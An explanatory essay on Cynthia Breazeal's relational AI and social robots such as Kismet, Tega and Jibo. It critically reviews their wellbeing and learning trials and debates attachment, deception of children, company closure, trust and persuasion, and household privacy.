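# Cynthia Breazeal on the ethics of relational AI, trust and attachment

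## What is relational AI, and why does Breazeal think it can help people flourish?

Cynthia Breazeal is a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the founders of social robotics, the field of building robots that interact with people through social signals such as gaze, speech, gesture and expressed emotion. As a graduate student in the 1990s she built Kismet, which roboticists generally regard as the first social robot. She founded and directs the Personal Robots Group at the MIT Media Lab. In 2012 she started a company to sell Jibo, a talking tabletop robot for the home. The company later closed, but her group kept using the robots for research. She is also MIT's dean for digital learning and directs MIT RAISE (Responsible AI for Social Empowerment and Education), a programme begun in 2021 that teaches schoolchildren how AI works and how to build things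 with it.

Breazeal uses the term "relational AI" for AI designed to form a relationship with a person over repeated, personalised interactions. In a conference talk reported by UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, she said that AI will not have fulfilled its potential unless it helps people to fulfil theirs. Her goal is human flourishing, or living well in a broad sense, which she says includes positive emotion, meaning, a sense of achievement and relationships. She argues that relational AI can help partly because there is a shortage of professionals and partly because of how people respond to machines. The second argument is an older, empirical claim that began with a question about robots in the home.

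### The social interface

Breazeal traces the idea to the day NASA landed the Sojourner rover on Mars. In Masters of Scale's *How to build robots that can live alongside us*, a podcast interview, she recalls wondering why engineers could send robots into oceans and volcanoes, and now to another planet, but had not put them in homes. She answered this more fully in an earlier interview, MIT's *Cynthia Breazeal MS '93, ScD '00*. Engineers had been designing robots for places far from people, but a home robot would have to deal with people, who act on beliefs and feelings that it cannot work out from the laws of physics. It would also have to succeed with anyone, whatever their age or schooling.

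Breazeal's model was the personal computer. Computers had been expensive machines for experts until somebody asked what it would take for anyone to use one. She thought part of the answer for robots lay in how people responded to the ones in the laboratory. These were simple six-legged machines based on insects, but people still treated them as living things with minds of their own. She reasoned that if people are going to understand robots in social terms anyway, designers should build robots to support that understanding, which would make the social interface the universal one.

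Kismet was her first attempt. Adult conversation was out of reach, so she modelled the robot on an infant and cast the person as its caregiver. Parents treat babies as if they were already socially intelligent, and the developmental psychology she was reading held that this treatment is crucial to babies developing social intelligence. She gave Kismet big eyes and babyish proportions to encourage adults to treat it the same way. She also programmed it with internal drives, so that when it needed a certain kind of interaction, its expressions prompted the person to provide it, much as a baby's do.

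She also still uses an image from that literature to describe good communication. Parent and infant are in a dance, where both constantly and simultaneously adjust to small cues of face, voice and timing. She compares talking to Siri to chess, where one side moves and then the other. Large language models had arrived by the time of the podcast interview, and she thought talking to them was still like chess. The distinction matters to her because she thinks the dance builds rapport, and that much of what comes after depends on that rapport. Her point is more about timing and attention than words, so a machine could talk very fluently and still fall short.

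### What counts as a relationship

Breazeal's group defines a relationship as a series of repeated, personalised social interactions that can elicit feelings of responsiveness and commitment, so rapport in a single encounter is not yet a relationship. On this account, a social interaction needs only two parties whose behaviour depends on each other's. Meeting a stranger's gaze in the street qualifies, and asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for tomorrow's weather and getting a reply probably does too. But the weather request doesn't affect the next exchange, and the person who made it doesn't feel any closer to Alexa afterwards.

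Relationships have a history, and friends draw on what they have done together before. Tega, a fluffy robot that the group built to help young children with language, does something similar when it chooses books for a child based on the reading ability the child showed in earlier sessions.

"Responsiveness and commitment" covers feelings such as rapport, closeness and attachment. With a robot, only the human feels them; the group says bluntly that robots have no feelings. Its concern is that people treat these machines, in some respects, as they treat other people, and it does not insist on the word "relationship". Breazeal's public language is warmer. In the talk that UVA Darden reported, she said a social robot should feel like "a someone rather than a something". She also called relational AI an "empathetic, collaborative ally", though by her group's definition "empathetic" can only describe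 how the machine behaves.

The definition does not mention a body. Breazeal describes social robotics as a set of capabilities that designers could put into a humanoid, a tabletop robot or a character on a screen, although she also thinks the body makes a difference.

### From scarce professionals to helpful companions

Breazeal's argument that relational AI can help people flourish starts from a shortage of trained professionals. In a webinar that Rawding summarises in *What you need to know about living with AI*, she picked out education, health care and ageing as the fields where AI could do most, because they have too few professionals to meet the need. In the United States, children from poorer families arrive at kindergarten less prepared than those from richer families. The number of older people is growing while the workforce that cares for them shrinks. Students who want help with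 their mental health face stigma as well as a shortage of professionals.

Breazeal calls the access to information and services that technology already gives people transactional. She thinks social and emotional support, which a search result does not provide, has a large effect on how people fare in the three fields she cares about. She says people bring more of themselves to a task and do better at it when a machine engages them socially and emotionally as well as intellectually.

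So designers should build AI that gives this support and adds to the human help around a person. Breazeal calls such machines "extenders of our human capacity". The principle has shaped particular designs. Tega plays a fellow learner, partly because the group did not want teachers to feel that a robot tutor was competing with them. In assisted living, Breazeal wants robots to connect residents with one another. Her company programmed Jibo to answer questions about religion by telling people, in effect, that it was only a robot and that they should talk to another person.

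This argument starts from people who have no professional to turn to, which is in some tension with its conclusion that robots add to professionals' support. Breazeal could fairly reply that for these people a robot should be compared with no help at all, and that seems correct for a student on a long waiting list. But the reply only works if nobody treats the robot as a reason to hire fewer people, and school districts and hospitals make that decision, not robot designers.

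Evidence supports her preference for supplementing people over replacing them. *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) describes a longitudinal comparison of a human and a robot mindfulness coach in which participants liked both but rated the human significantly higher. A robot therefore seems to be the weaker option when a good human coach is available.

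*Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) raises two other difficulties. First, putting a wellbeing robot in everyone's home is currently infeasible, which is a problem for an argument that begins with scarcity. Second, a robot does not have to be a companion to improve someone's wellbeing. If that is right, a robot that only coaches might be enough, and the relationship would be optional.

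### Three trials with adults

Whether the relationship helps is something researchers can test, and Breazeal's group has done so with adults in three trials outside the laboratory.

In the earliest study, *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) tested a weight-loss coach with 45 people who were trying to lose weight and whose average age was 50. A third of them got Autom, a countertop robot with a moving head, eyes, a voice and a touchscreen. Another third got a computer with the same touchscreen and software, but no eyes, camera or voice. The rest got a paper log based on one from a Boston hospital's weight clinic. Participants were to record their food and exercise every day for four weeks, and could then continue for two more.

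The software tracked the relationship as well as the diet. Each day it asked the user two questions from the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire therapists use to measure trust and shared purpose between themselves and a client. From the ninth day, it compared the average of the latest eight answers with the average of the eight before them. If the average had fallen by more than 25 points on a 600-point scale, the program classed the relationship as needing repair and switched to dialogue about the relationship.

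| Group | Average days of use | Average body weight lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | 50.6 | 2.2% |
| Computer | 36.2 | 2.0% |
| Paper log | 26.7 | 2.4% |

People with the robot kept going longest, on average past the end of the six weeks. The differences in use were statistically significant, though the test statistics imply that the analysis covered only 33 of the 45 participants. Kidd and Breazeal write in their abstract that robot users tracked their diet for nearly twice as long as people using the other methods. That is about right for the paper log, but robot users lasted only about 40 per cent longer than computer users. They also reported a much closer alliance with their device. On a scale where 0 meant the strongest agreement with statements about trust and common goals, robot users averaged 68 and computer users 234.

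Weight loss was the same in all three groups. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they expected anyone who joined such a study to lose a little weight, and the benefits of longer tracking to appear only later. The prediction is sensible, but a six-week trial cannot test for those later benefits. In her MIT interview, Breazeal said that people were "more successful" with the robot than with the computer, which was true of sticking with the programme but not of losing weight.

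The second trial focused on wellbeing rather than dieting. In *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing* (2020), Jeong, Alghowinem and colleagues put Jibo robots in the dormitory rooms of MIT undergraduates. Forty-two students enrolled and 35 finished. The robot led each student through seven sessions of three to six minutes, based on exercises from positive psychology, which studies what helps people thrive. In one session, students wrote down three things that had gone well that day and why. In another, the robot asked them to write a letter of thanks to somebody they had never properly thanked. Between sessions, Jibo greeted them by name, told jokes and read out the weather, because the researchers hoped that everyday usefulness would build rapport.

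Students' scores rose on all three main measures. Psychological wellbeing went from 21.3 to 26.0 out of 42, mood from 6.8 to 7.6 out of 10, and readiness to change their behaviour from 7.2 to 8.1 out of 10. But every student had a robot, so the study had no comparison group. In the fuller report, *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being*, Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the robot's mere presence, or filling in the questionnaires, could have raised the scores. They counter that a rise is surprising because an earlier study had found that students' wellbeing normally falls over a semester.

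That does make a pure fluke less likely. But by the researchers' own calculation, wellbeing rose by more than two standard deviations after between 20 and 45 minutes of exercises in total. Such a large gain from so little time is a reason to suspect that students' expectations, or their goodwill towards the project, accounted for some of it.

In the same report, Jeong and colleagues tested the relational claim more directly, with mixed results. If rapport makes the exercises work better, students with a stronger alliance should have gained more. A stronger alliance was associated with greater readiness to change (a correlation of 0.41), but not with greater gains in wellbeing or mood, where the correlations were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The part of the questionnaire that measures the emotional bond had no significant correlation with any of the three outcomes.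 A study of 35 people could easily miss a modest link, but the researchers' summary, that alliance with the robot further improved the effectiveness of the sessions, still goes beyond these results.

The third trial is the best designed of the three for this question. Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues (2023), in *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-being*, compared three kinds of robot over eight weeks with seventy people. The first had only assistant-like skills. The second, a coach, added positive psychology exercises and delivered them as an instructor would. The third, a companion, delivered the same exercises as a supportive peer would. Since the coach and the companion taught the same exercises, a difference between them should come from the manner of delivery.

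*A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being* reports that the companion was the most effective at building an alliance and at improving wellbeing and readiness for change. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jeong (2022), in *Designing and Deploying Robotic Companions to Improve Human Psychological Wellbeing*, a doctoral thesis that Breazeal supervised, reports that the trial covered 80 homes across the United States and that the companion also reduced negative feelings. Breazeal said on Masters of Scale that the companion's benefits had also lasted better when the team tested people again later.

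This supports the middle step of her argument and answers the objection that a coach would do just as well, at least for these exercises in these homes. But the participants' isolation may have contributed to the result. Breazeal recalls them saying repeatedly how much Jibo's presence meant to them while they were cut off from other people. A companion has more to offer somebody who has not left the house for weeks than somebody with a full social life, so the advantage over a coach could well be smaller in ordinary times.

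In all three trials, members of the team that designed the robot also ran the study, and they relied heavily on participants' own reports. People who have had a friendly researcher install a robot in their room may be inclined to say it helped. Kidd also had a commercial stake, since by the time the weight-loss paper came out he was at Intuitive Automata, the company that was to sell the coach. Robohub introduced an interview with him by saying the prototype had drastically improved the chance of successful weight loss, which the trial had not found. These problems don't make the results wrong, and Kidd and Breazeal did publish the flat weight figures. But trials like these are better evidence that people will accept a robot and use it for some weeks than that their lives go better afterwards.

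Work by other teams, mostly with older people, has had mixed results. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* cites a meta-analysis in which social robots significantly reduced depression and loneliness among residents of long-term care. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* found both positive and null results. In one two-month study, thirty older adults who lived alone and had a care robot improved on loneliness, isolation and depression compared with thirty without one. In another, with a different robot, loneliness and depression fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

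There is little evidence over longer periods. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 who had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. After 18 months, they said they enjoyed talking to the robot, and four wanted to keep using it, but their scores on standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Five people are too few to settle anything, but they illustrate that someone can keep liking a companion robot without any measurable gain in wellbeing.

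### The case for a body

Breazeal believes a physical robot strengthens these effects. She told Masters of Scale that her group's overarching finding is that social and emotional engagement is stronger and lasts longer when it is anchored in a physical interaction. But she thinks a body will not add much if the social side of a task is irrelevant to how well it goes. She also doesn't think the body needs to look human. She has yet to see a more humanlike design lead to better outcomes, and people quickly notice when a near-human machine behaves slightly wrongly.

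Of the three adult trials, only the weight-loss study compared a robot with a screen. Breazeal has stressed that the computer had the same dialogue and gave the same advice. But Autom also spoke aloud, while the computer showed silent text, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the body from that of the voice. A talking computer with an animated face might have closed some or all of the gap. The student trial had no screen group. Everyone in the pandemic trial had a robot, and the trial varied the robot's manner, which phone software could copy at much lower cost.

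## Is it wrong to build machines that people grow attached to?

If Jibo did more good as a companion than as a coach because people bonded with it, then the bond is part of how the product works, and its designers need to justify creating it. Critics were challenging this kind of design about a decade before Jibo went on sale.

### A machine that cannot care

The sociologist Sherry Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, argued that a relationship depends on what both parties feel, and a robot feels nothing. Robots such as Kismet make eye contact, follow people's movements and seem to need looking after. People evolved to take such behaviour as a sign that a creature is aware of them. They start caring for the machine, then want it to care about them, and end up imagining its side of the relationship. Turkle calls reciprocation from a robot "pure fantasy", whereas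 a friend who lets you down was at least capable of caring.

Explaining how a robot works seems to change little about how people respond to it. In 2001 Turkle and several colleagues, including Breazeal, introduced thirty children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children tried to comfort the robot and wanted to sing to it. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

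*In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, makes a stricter argument about older people in care. They think that caring for someone involves sharing their frailties, as when a friend's suffering moves us to tears, and that a robot cannot do this. So an older person who feels cared for by a robot must be mistaken. Most people want to be loved, not merely to believe they are, so the mistake does not give them what they want, however happy it makes them. Anyone who deliberately causes that mistake is manipulating them, even with kind intentions.

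They also doubt that something with an off switch can be a friend. Friends and pets make inconvenient demands because they have needs of their own. Sellers of robot companions instead advertise a companion that its owner can pause.

Sparrow and Sparrow's argument is weak where it claims that people benefit only if they are deluded. They count unconscious reactions as delusions, as well as beliefs, but by that standard anyone who cries at a film is deluded. They also consider people who enjoy a robot with no illusions about it, and compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but unlikely to improve anyone's life for long. The eight-week pandemic trial is some evidence against that prediction, although wellbeing scores don't measure what the participants believed about Jibo.

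They also predict that care homes will use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intend, because staff account for 75 to 80 per cent of running costs in high-care homes. *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care* counters that critics who make such slippery-slope arguments have not shown that the outcome is likely. That objection is fair, but staff costs do give the homes a motive to make the cuts.

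### A different kind of bond

*Authenticity and Co-Design*, a chapter about children by Boulicault, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, gives the fullest answer from Breazeal's group. The two lead authors are philosophers and Breazeal is the last of five names, so the argument is not hers alone. The group thinks that people who call relationships with such machines inauthentic are conflating two complaints, that the relationships are unreal and that they are deceptive.

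They begin by warning against judging other people's attachments from outside. The theologian Julia Watts Belser, who uses a wheelchair, describes an intimate connection with it that is central to her experience, though many people speak of wheelchair users as "bound" to their chairs. The authors grant that a robot is not much like a wheelchair, but they want critics to be less sure of their intuitions and to ask the people who have the relationship.

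They accept that a robot does not feel for a child who has stubbed her toe, and would not care if it never saw her again. A person who behaved that way would not be a friend. But a dog is indifferent to a thoughtful note, and people don't consider a bond with a dog fake. People judge that bond by different standards, and a bond with a robot might have its own standards too.

The comparison only partly supports their argument. A dog can't appreciate a note, but it is pleased when its owner comes home, so it meets Turkle's condition that the other party feels something. The example shows that one side of a relationship can lack human feelings, but not that it can lack feelings altogether. Jacqueline Kory-Westlund, another of the five authors, had used better examples in *Making new (robot) friends*, an MIT Media Lab post from her time as a doctoral student. She points out that people become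 deeply attached to security blankets, cars and characters in books, none of which love them back, and asks why a significant relationship has to be reciprocal.

Perhaps it doesn't matter that a blanket can't return a child's affection, but nobody designed a blanket to tell a child that it likes her. Turkle had already drawn this distinction, arguing that a child supplies all of a teddy bear's feelings, whereas a robot that cries or demands a hug prompts the child to believe it has feelings of its own. If that is right, the attachment is wrong because the robot's behaviour encourages it under false pretences, and the objection that the robot's feelings are unreal becomes an objection to deception.

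The group has also studied how children see robots. In *Assessing Children's Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) had children arrange eight pictures on a line between a woman at position 1 and a table at position 10. Eighty-six children did this after one session with the robot Tega, and another 49 did it at the start and end of an eight-session study. The accompanying table gives the average positions of six of the pictures.

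| Picture | One session | Eight sessions, start | Eight sessions, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baby | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Cat | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Tega | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Teddy bear | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Film robot | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Computer | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Boulicault and colleagues report that children often placed Tega between a computer and a cat, and conclude that it may be a different kind of thing to them. The averages do fall in that order, but after one session the difference between Tega and the cat was not statistically significant, and in the longer study Tega ended up close to the teddy bear and the film robot. Positions on the task's single line from woman to table also differ only by degree, so the task can show that children find Tega less like a person than a cat is, but not that they see it as different in kind.

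In a second study, *Measuring Young Children’s Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots* (2018), Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues arranged seven sessions with Tega for 44 children at three Boston-area schools. To measure closeness, they showed each child seven pairs of circles that overlapped more and more, and asked which pair best matched the child's relationship with a best friend, a parent, a pet or favourite toy, the robot and a film villain. On average, children felt about as close to Tega as to their pets and toys, and less close than to friends and parents. This should reassure anyone who fears that a robot will displace a child's parents, though these children had only seven sessions with Tega.

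### Are the children pretending?

The group doesn't deny that its robots can look deceptive. Tega leans forward, widens its eyes and says "Ooh!", and an earlier robot, Green the DragonBot, told children that it liked playing with them. But Boulicault and colleagues argue that children may not be fooled. One child said he would cheer up a sad robot by buying it "robot ice cream", so perhaps children also think of "robot feelings" as different from human ones. Children also knowingly pretend that Winnie the Pooh and Furby, a talking electronic toy, have feelings, and adults join in.

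Furby is an unfortunate example of a machine that people grow attached to. Turkle describes a study in which thirty children took Furbies home. The toy starts out speaking its own language and gradually switches to English, yet most of the children were convinced they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby cured. One five-year-old was confident that hers loved her back.

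The group's own interviews also support this. Kory Westlund and colleagues asked children whether Tega really liked them or was just pretending, and the children tended to say that it really did. Some of the other questions began "Let's pretend", so the children may have answered those as part of a game, but here they could have said Tega was pretending and most did not. They could also be literal about the machine. Two said Tega wouldn't help another child because it had no legs, then decided it would if it didn't have to move.

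Breazeal told Masters of Scale that children were "not confused" about Tega. The studies partly support her, since they found that children don't take Tega for a human friend. But children can know that Tega is a robot and still believe it likes them, and the critics worry about that second belief.

### When deceiving a child might be acceptable

Boulicault and colleagues also have a reply that doesn't depend on what children believe. Parents let children believe in the tooth fairy and hide vegetables in their dinner, and most people think this is fine. It would be different if a food company hid vegetables in a children's snack without telling the public, because the decision to deceive a child belongs to her parents. So whether a deceptive robot is acceptable depends on who decides to deceive the child and why. They think helping a child learn is the sort of purpose that can justify it.

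This makes the evidence on learning morally relevant. In the eight-week study, 49 children played language games with Tega once a week, and those who reported a closer relationship did better on vocabulary and story recall. The study's summary is that the closer the relationship, the more effectively the child learns, which sounds like cause and effect, but a correlation can't establish that. A talkative, sociable child may warm to the robot and also pick up words faster, and a child who is doing well at a game probably likes her playmate more.

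An experiment described in the MIT Media Lab post comes closer to an answer. It compared a robot with an expressive voice to one with a flat voice. Children with the expressive robot remembered the story more accurately and used its key words more often. But an expressive voice can hold a child's attention without any relationship. To justify the deception, the group would need to show that the deception itself helps children learn, for example by showing that they learn less from an equally lively Tega that never implies it likes them.

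The post also reports that it made little difference whether adults introduced the robot to children as a friend or as a machine. Telling children at the start that the robot is a machine therefore seems to have little downside, although it doesn't seem to do much to correct how they see it either.

### Sharing the decision

Boulicault and colleagues conclude that designers must not decide alone, because the answer depends on who decides. They call for co-design, in which the people affected share the decisions rather than only supplying information. The makers of a meditation app could interview users and use what they learned to keep them on the app longer. In co-design, the users would also have a say in that choice. Boulicault and colleagues rule out abusive or oppressive relationships regardless of what parents think.

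Their example is Tega's role as a fellow learner. Many parents and teachers first assumed it would act as a teacher, but when the group asked what they wanted, many preferred a peer. Teachers liked the idea of a practice partner that would not judge children. Children responded better when a robot invited them to play a story game than when it told them to practise storytelling.

So the group gave Tega childlike language and a soft, brightly coloured body like a pet's. They also had it answer some questions about words and stories incorrectly, partly to make it seem less of an authority and partly to show children that mistakes are part of learning. Many parents wanted to be involved, and sixteen families tried a game in which the robots spoke only French and parents prompted children to use the new words.

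These are real changes, and the robot's mistakes are a clever one because they make children less likely to defer to it. But the researchers list meetings, surveys, interviews and focus groups as their methods, and by their own definition these are only user research unless the participants also make decisions. They describe going back to the lab to work people's views into the design, which suggests that they made the final decisions themselves. None of the changes settles whether a robot should act as if it likes a child, a question they argue parents should help decide. They even illustrate the new design's success with a child who said he knew that Green liked playing with him.

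Sparrow and Sparrow also end by proposing a procedure, and theirs is harder on designers. They would gather a representative group of older people, give them time and access to experts on both sides, and ask whether they want robot carers at all. The alternatives would include more expensive human care, because they think asking people to choose between a robot and nobody misrepresents the options. This challenges Breazeal's argument from scarcity. In the published version of their chapter, her group does allow that the right number of child–robot relationships might be none. But a team that has already started building a robot is unlikely to hear or welcome that answer.

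Parents consent for their children all the time, and it would be odd to let them choose a school but not a reading robot. But their authority depends on acting in the child's interests, and nobody yet knows what years with such a robot do to a child, so for now they would be agreeing to an experiment. The families who helped design Tega also can't consent for families who meet it later, so a parent whose child's class gets one would need a way to say no.

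The reply doesn't apply to adults. It excuses some deception because children are in adults' charge, and the authors say that controlling adults in the same way would often be wrong. A robot for adults would need a different defence, presumably that it doesn't deceive them. The authors do ask whether the purpose of a deception is to sell more toys, and their snack example implies that a company must not make the decision alone. But they don't explain what would make a company that sells the bond share that decision.

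### When the company closes

Breazeal ran such a firm. In the podcast episode *Why do all social robots fail in the market?*, Bartneck (2020) recounts that Jibo's crowdfunding campaign raised more than $3 million in 2014 and that investors added another $60 million. The robot took nearly four years to reach buyers and cost $899. By then Amazon and Google were selling cheaper speakers that were better at answering questions. Jibo's advantage was its personality, and Breazeal had promoted it as technology that would treat you like a human being and be a partner instead of a tool.

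The company did set limits. When people asked Jibo about religion, it sent them back to other people, which Breazeal describes as an attempt at "healthy boundaries". That is a sensible rule about what a robot should advise on, but it does little about affection. A child can hear that Jibo is just a robot and love it anyway, much as the children did with Cog. Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest a more direct safeguard, in which a robot would measure how attached a child is and, if the attachment is too strong, recommend that the child go to a person for help. Autom, the weight-loss coach, did the opposite and checked for a weakening bond. To use the safeguard Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest, somebody would have to decide how much attachment is too much.

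Jibo's company closed in 2018, a year after sales began. Rana el Kaliouby, who hosted Breazeal on the Masters of Scale podcast, recalled that her son, about six or seven at the time, was in tears when he learned that Jibo would go offline. The family also had an Alexa, but Jibo had a character. El Kaliouby had wondered whether her son was getting too attached, and she asked Breazeal whether other families had seen the same thing. Breazeal said that everybody felt the loss, and that in making Jibo matter to people her team had "definitely achieved that aspect of the design". She then turned to the subjects that Jibo would not discuss. That doesn't answer the worry about attachment, because the boy wasn't upset about anything Jibo had said.

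When Breazeal graduated, Kismet had to stay with the laboratory that had paid for it. Turkle reports that she described a sharp sense of loss and that building another Kismet would not have been the same. The children with broken Furbies felt that way about replacements too. A refund or a newer model, then, doesn't make up for losing a particular robot that someone is attached to.

Sparrow and Sparrow wrote about robots that their owners can turn off, but Jibo also depended on its maker staying in business. Pet owners face loss too, but not because a company has run out of money. A maker that encourages attachment should at least tell buyers beforehand what will stop working if the company fails, and should build the robot to keep some of its character without the company's servers. Sony discontinued its robot dog Aibo in 2006 despite protests from fans, but Frederic Kaplan, a researcher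 who had worked on it, told Bartneck in 2020 that he still used his occasionally.

A company can't pay for any of this once it is bankrupt, so it has to plan for how the relationship will end while it is still designing the robot. That would be a good subject for co-design, but none of the changes Boulicault and colleagues describe concerns how a child's relationship with Tega should end.

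## What do makers owe people who trust a machine in their home?

A maker has duties long before its company closes, because a companion robot watches and listens to the people around it for as long as it is in use. The kind of relationship Breazeal describes depends on that. She told Masters of Scale that a robot may draw on speech, tone of voice and touch, and on heart rate and skin response if the person wears a sensor. To be a good companion, the robot also has to remember some of what it learns from one day to the next, even though forgetting it all would protect privacy better.

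The signals that make a robot good company also give it influence. *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier evidence that people disclose more to chatbots that seem more human and are readier to follow their product recommendations. So the warmth that keeps a dieter filling in her food diary might also lead her to confide in the robot and buy what it suggests. Breazeal has co-authored three experiments on how people come to trust and obey robots.

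### Signals that win trust

One of them used Nexi, a humanoid robot about four feet tall with a mobile face and arms. Before bringing in the robot, Breazeal's collaborators, mostly psychologists, had 86 students talk in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by online chat, and then play a game. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. Students who had met face to face predicted their partner's generosity more accurately. No single gesture predicted stinginess, but students who more often touched their hands or face, crossed their arms and leaned away tended to give less.

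Next, 64 people talked to Nexi for ten minutes each. The robot made those four gestures with 31 of them and other conversational gestures with the other 33. People who saw the four gestures trusted Nexi less, by roughly three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but liked it just as much. Those who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. The gestures had no separate effect on the tokens, and the link between trust and giving is only a correlation, so the experiment provides stronger evidence about people's feelings toward Nexi than about their behavior.

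The students' gestures carried some information about how they would play. People also responded to the gestures when Nexi made them, even though the experimenters had randomly chosen who would see them and they therefore carried no such information. A designer who knows which movements make people trust a robot less can leave them out, whether or not the robot's advice or the company behind it deserves trust.

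Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants*, found something similar with 17 children aged 3 to 5. Each child met two furry dragon robots. One looked at whoever was speaking, while the other moved roughly as much but looked in random directions unless it was talking. When the experimenter showed them an unfamiliar animal and asked which robot might know its name, 14 children picked the attentive one. The robots then gave different made-up names. Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's answer and three accepted the other's, a difference just short of statistical significance.

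The children liked both robots equally, dividing stickers almost evenly between them, so liking doesn't explain the result. Breazeal and colleagues suggest that the children picked up on the robot's responsiveness "arguably outside of any conscious awareness". Attentiveness is a fair clue to how well a person will answer, since someone who isn't following the conversation may well answer badly, but a robot can hold eye contact perfectly without knowing anything about animals.

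It is less clear whether young children trust robots more than people. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes a study in which younger children accepted new information more readily from a person than from a robot, even when both had been wrong before. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes another in which younger children tended to trust the robot more.

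The third experiment, reported in *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009), tested obedience by having a humanoid robot ask visitors to Boston's Museum of Science for a donation. Siegel's (2009) master's thesis, also called *Persuasive Robotics*, gives the details. Each visitor had just received five $1 bills for taking part. The robot explained how it worked, then asked for money in a recorded male or female voice. Among the 87 people in this part of the study, men gave more often to the female voice, while the voice made little difference to women. Men also gave the female voice more on average, $2.78 against $1.96, but that difference was not statistically significant. Siegel's team ran each voice in long blocks instead of switching between visitors, so differences in the crowd could account for some of the effect.

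The robot asked people to give money to the MIT Media Lab, where Breazeal's group worked on it. Nobody was harmed by losing a few dollars they had just received, but a home robot could use the same methods to raise money for its maker from people who have known it for years.

### The person behind the robot

In all three experiments, a hidden person controlled at least part of what the robot did. Nexi's voice belonged to a woman in the next room, who could see and hear the participant through the robot's cameras and microphones. Each dragon robot contained a phone that streamed sound and pictures to a remote operator. At the museum, an operator behind a curtain watched through a concealed camera.

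Roboticists call this a Wizard-of-Oz study. They often use it with children because speech recognition works less well on children's speech, as Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2017) explain in *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*.

Two years earlier, in *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015) discussed the ethical problems in two situations that arose during robot studies with children. In one, children told secrets to robots. In the other, researchers deceived children about whether the robot was acting by itself. The paper raises questions about children's privacy, how much trust matters in a relationship, the deception built into Wizard-of-Oz studies, and what children take robots to be.

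The two situations are worse in combination. A child who confides in a robot thinks only the robot is listening, when an adult she has never met may be hearing every word. The researchers owe her an honest explanation, in words she can follow, of who can hear her. They shouldn't promise her secrecy, because an adult who hears that a child is in danger ought to act on it. PsyPost reports that children in one study were more likely to choose the robot than the person for sharing secrets, so this is not a rare case.

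Kory Westlund and Breazeal think many of these questions will remain as robots become autonomous, and that they also apply to other vulnerable people. That seems right, because even without a stranger operating the robot, a company's server can keep every conversation and its staff could listen later.

### What Jibo could see and hear

Breazeal has said little publicly about the data Jibo collected. In Popular Science's *Jibo Creator Cynthia Breazeal Is Building A Robot For Every Home*, an interview from early 2016, she described Jibo as a platform on which developers could build applications. These could use its cameras, voice recognition and touchscreen to take photographs, help with home security or read to children. She did not say there whether developers could keep what the sensors picked up. Years later, on Masters of Scale, she explained which subjects Jibo would decline to discuss,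 but not where its recordings went, how long the company kept them or whether it could share or sell them.

Opening the robot to outside developers meant that a buyer might have to trust all of them as well as Breazeal's company. Breazeal wants a social robot in every home, so she has good reason to raise this herself, even though a short magazine interview can't cover everything and such details usually go in a privacy policy.

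A Forbes report defended Jibo before it went on sale. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the report argued that Jibo would not collect data silently and that its presence would give people "visceral notice", which would be more powerful than any privacy policy.

This argument has some merit, since a policy is easier to ignore than a robot that turns to face you. But the turn gives people notice only that the robot is watching now, not of how its data will be stored or shared. Designers can also build a robot that records people while it seems to be attending to something else. The inattentive dragon robot looked away from children while its phone could still stream them to an operator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked families to consider a robot that keeps its long-range microphones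 on as it goes down the hallway to collect the rubbish, when few people would think it was listening to them.

Most people object when a robot conceals what it records. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024) describes a survey about a housekeeping robot that secretly filmed in a holiday rental. Only 23.6 per cent of respondents offered a justification, such as keeping visitors safe.

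### What households ask for

Li and colleagues invited 15 American households (36 people aged 3 to 67) to a laboratory furnished as a living room and had them design a robot that respected their privacy. The participants worked with Temi, a wheeled robot, and this time the researchers told them early on that a person was operating it.

The households did not trust robots or their manufacturers with personal data. They wanted to store recordings at home, decide how long the robot kept them and restrict each recording to the people it concerned. They also wanted covers for the sensors, a clear light or sound whenever the sensors were on, and control over which rooms the robot could enter and when. Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 adults who already used smart-home devices and chatbots, and heard similar requests for physical controls and recording indicators. If a child was using the robot,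 participants wanted complete control over the data and preferred that the robot ask permission each time it used any.

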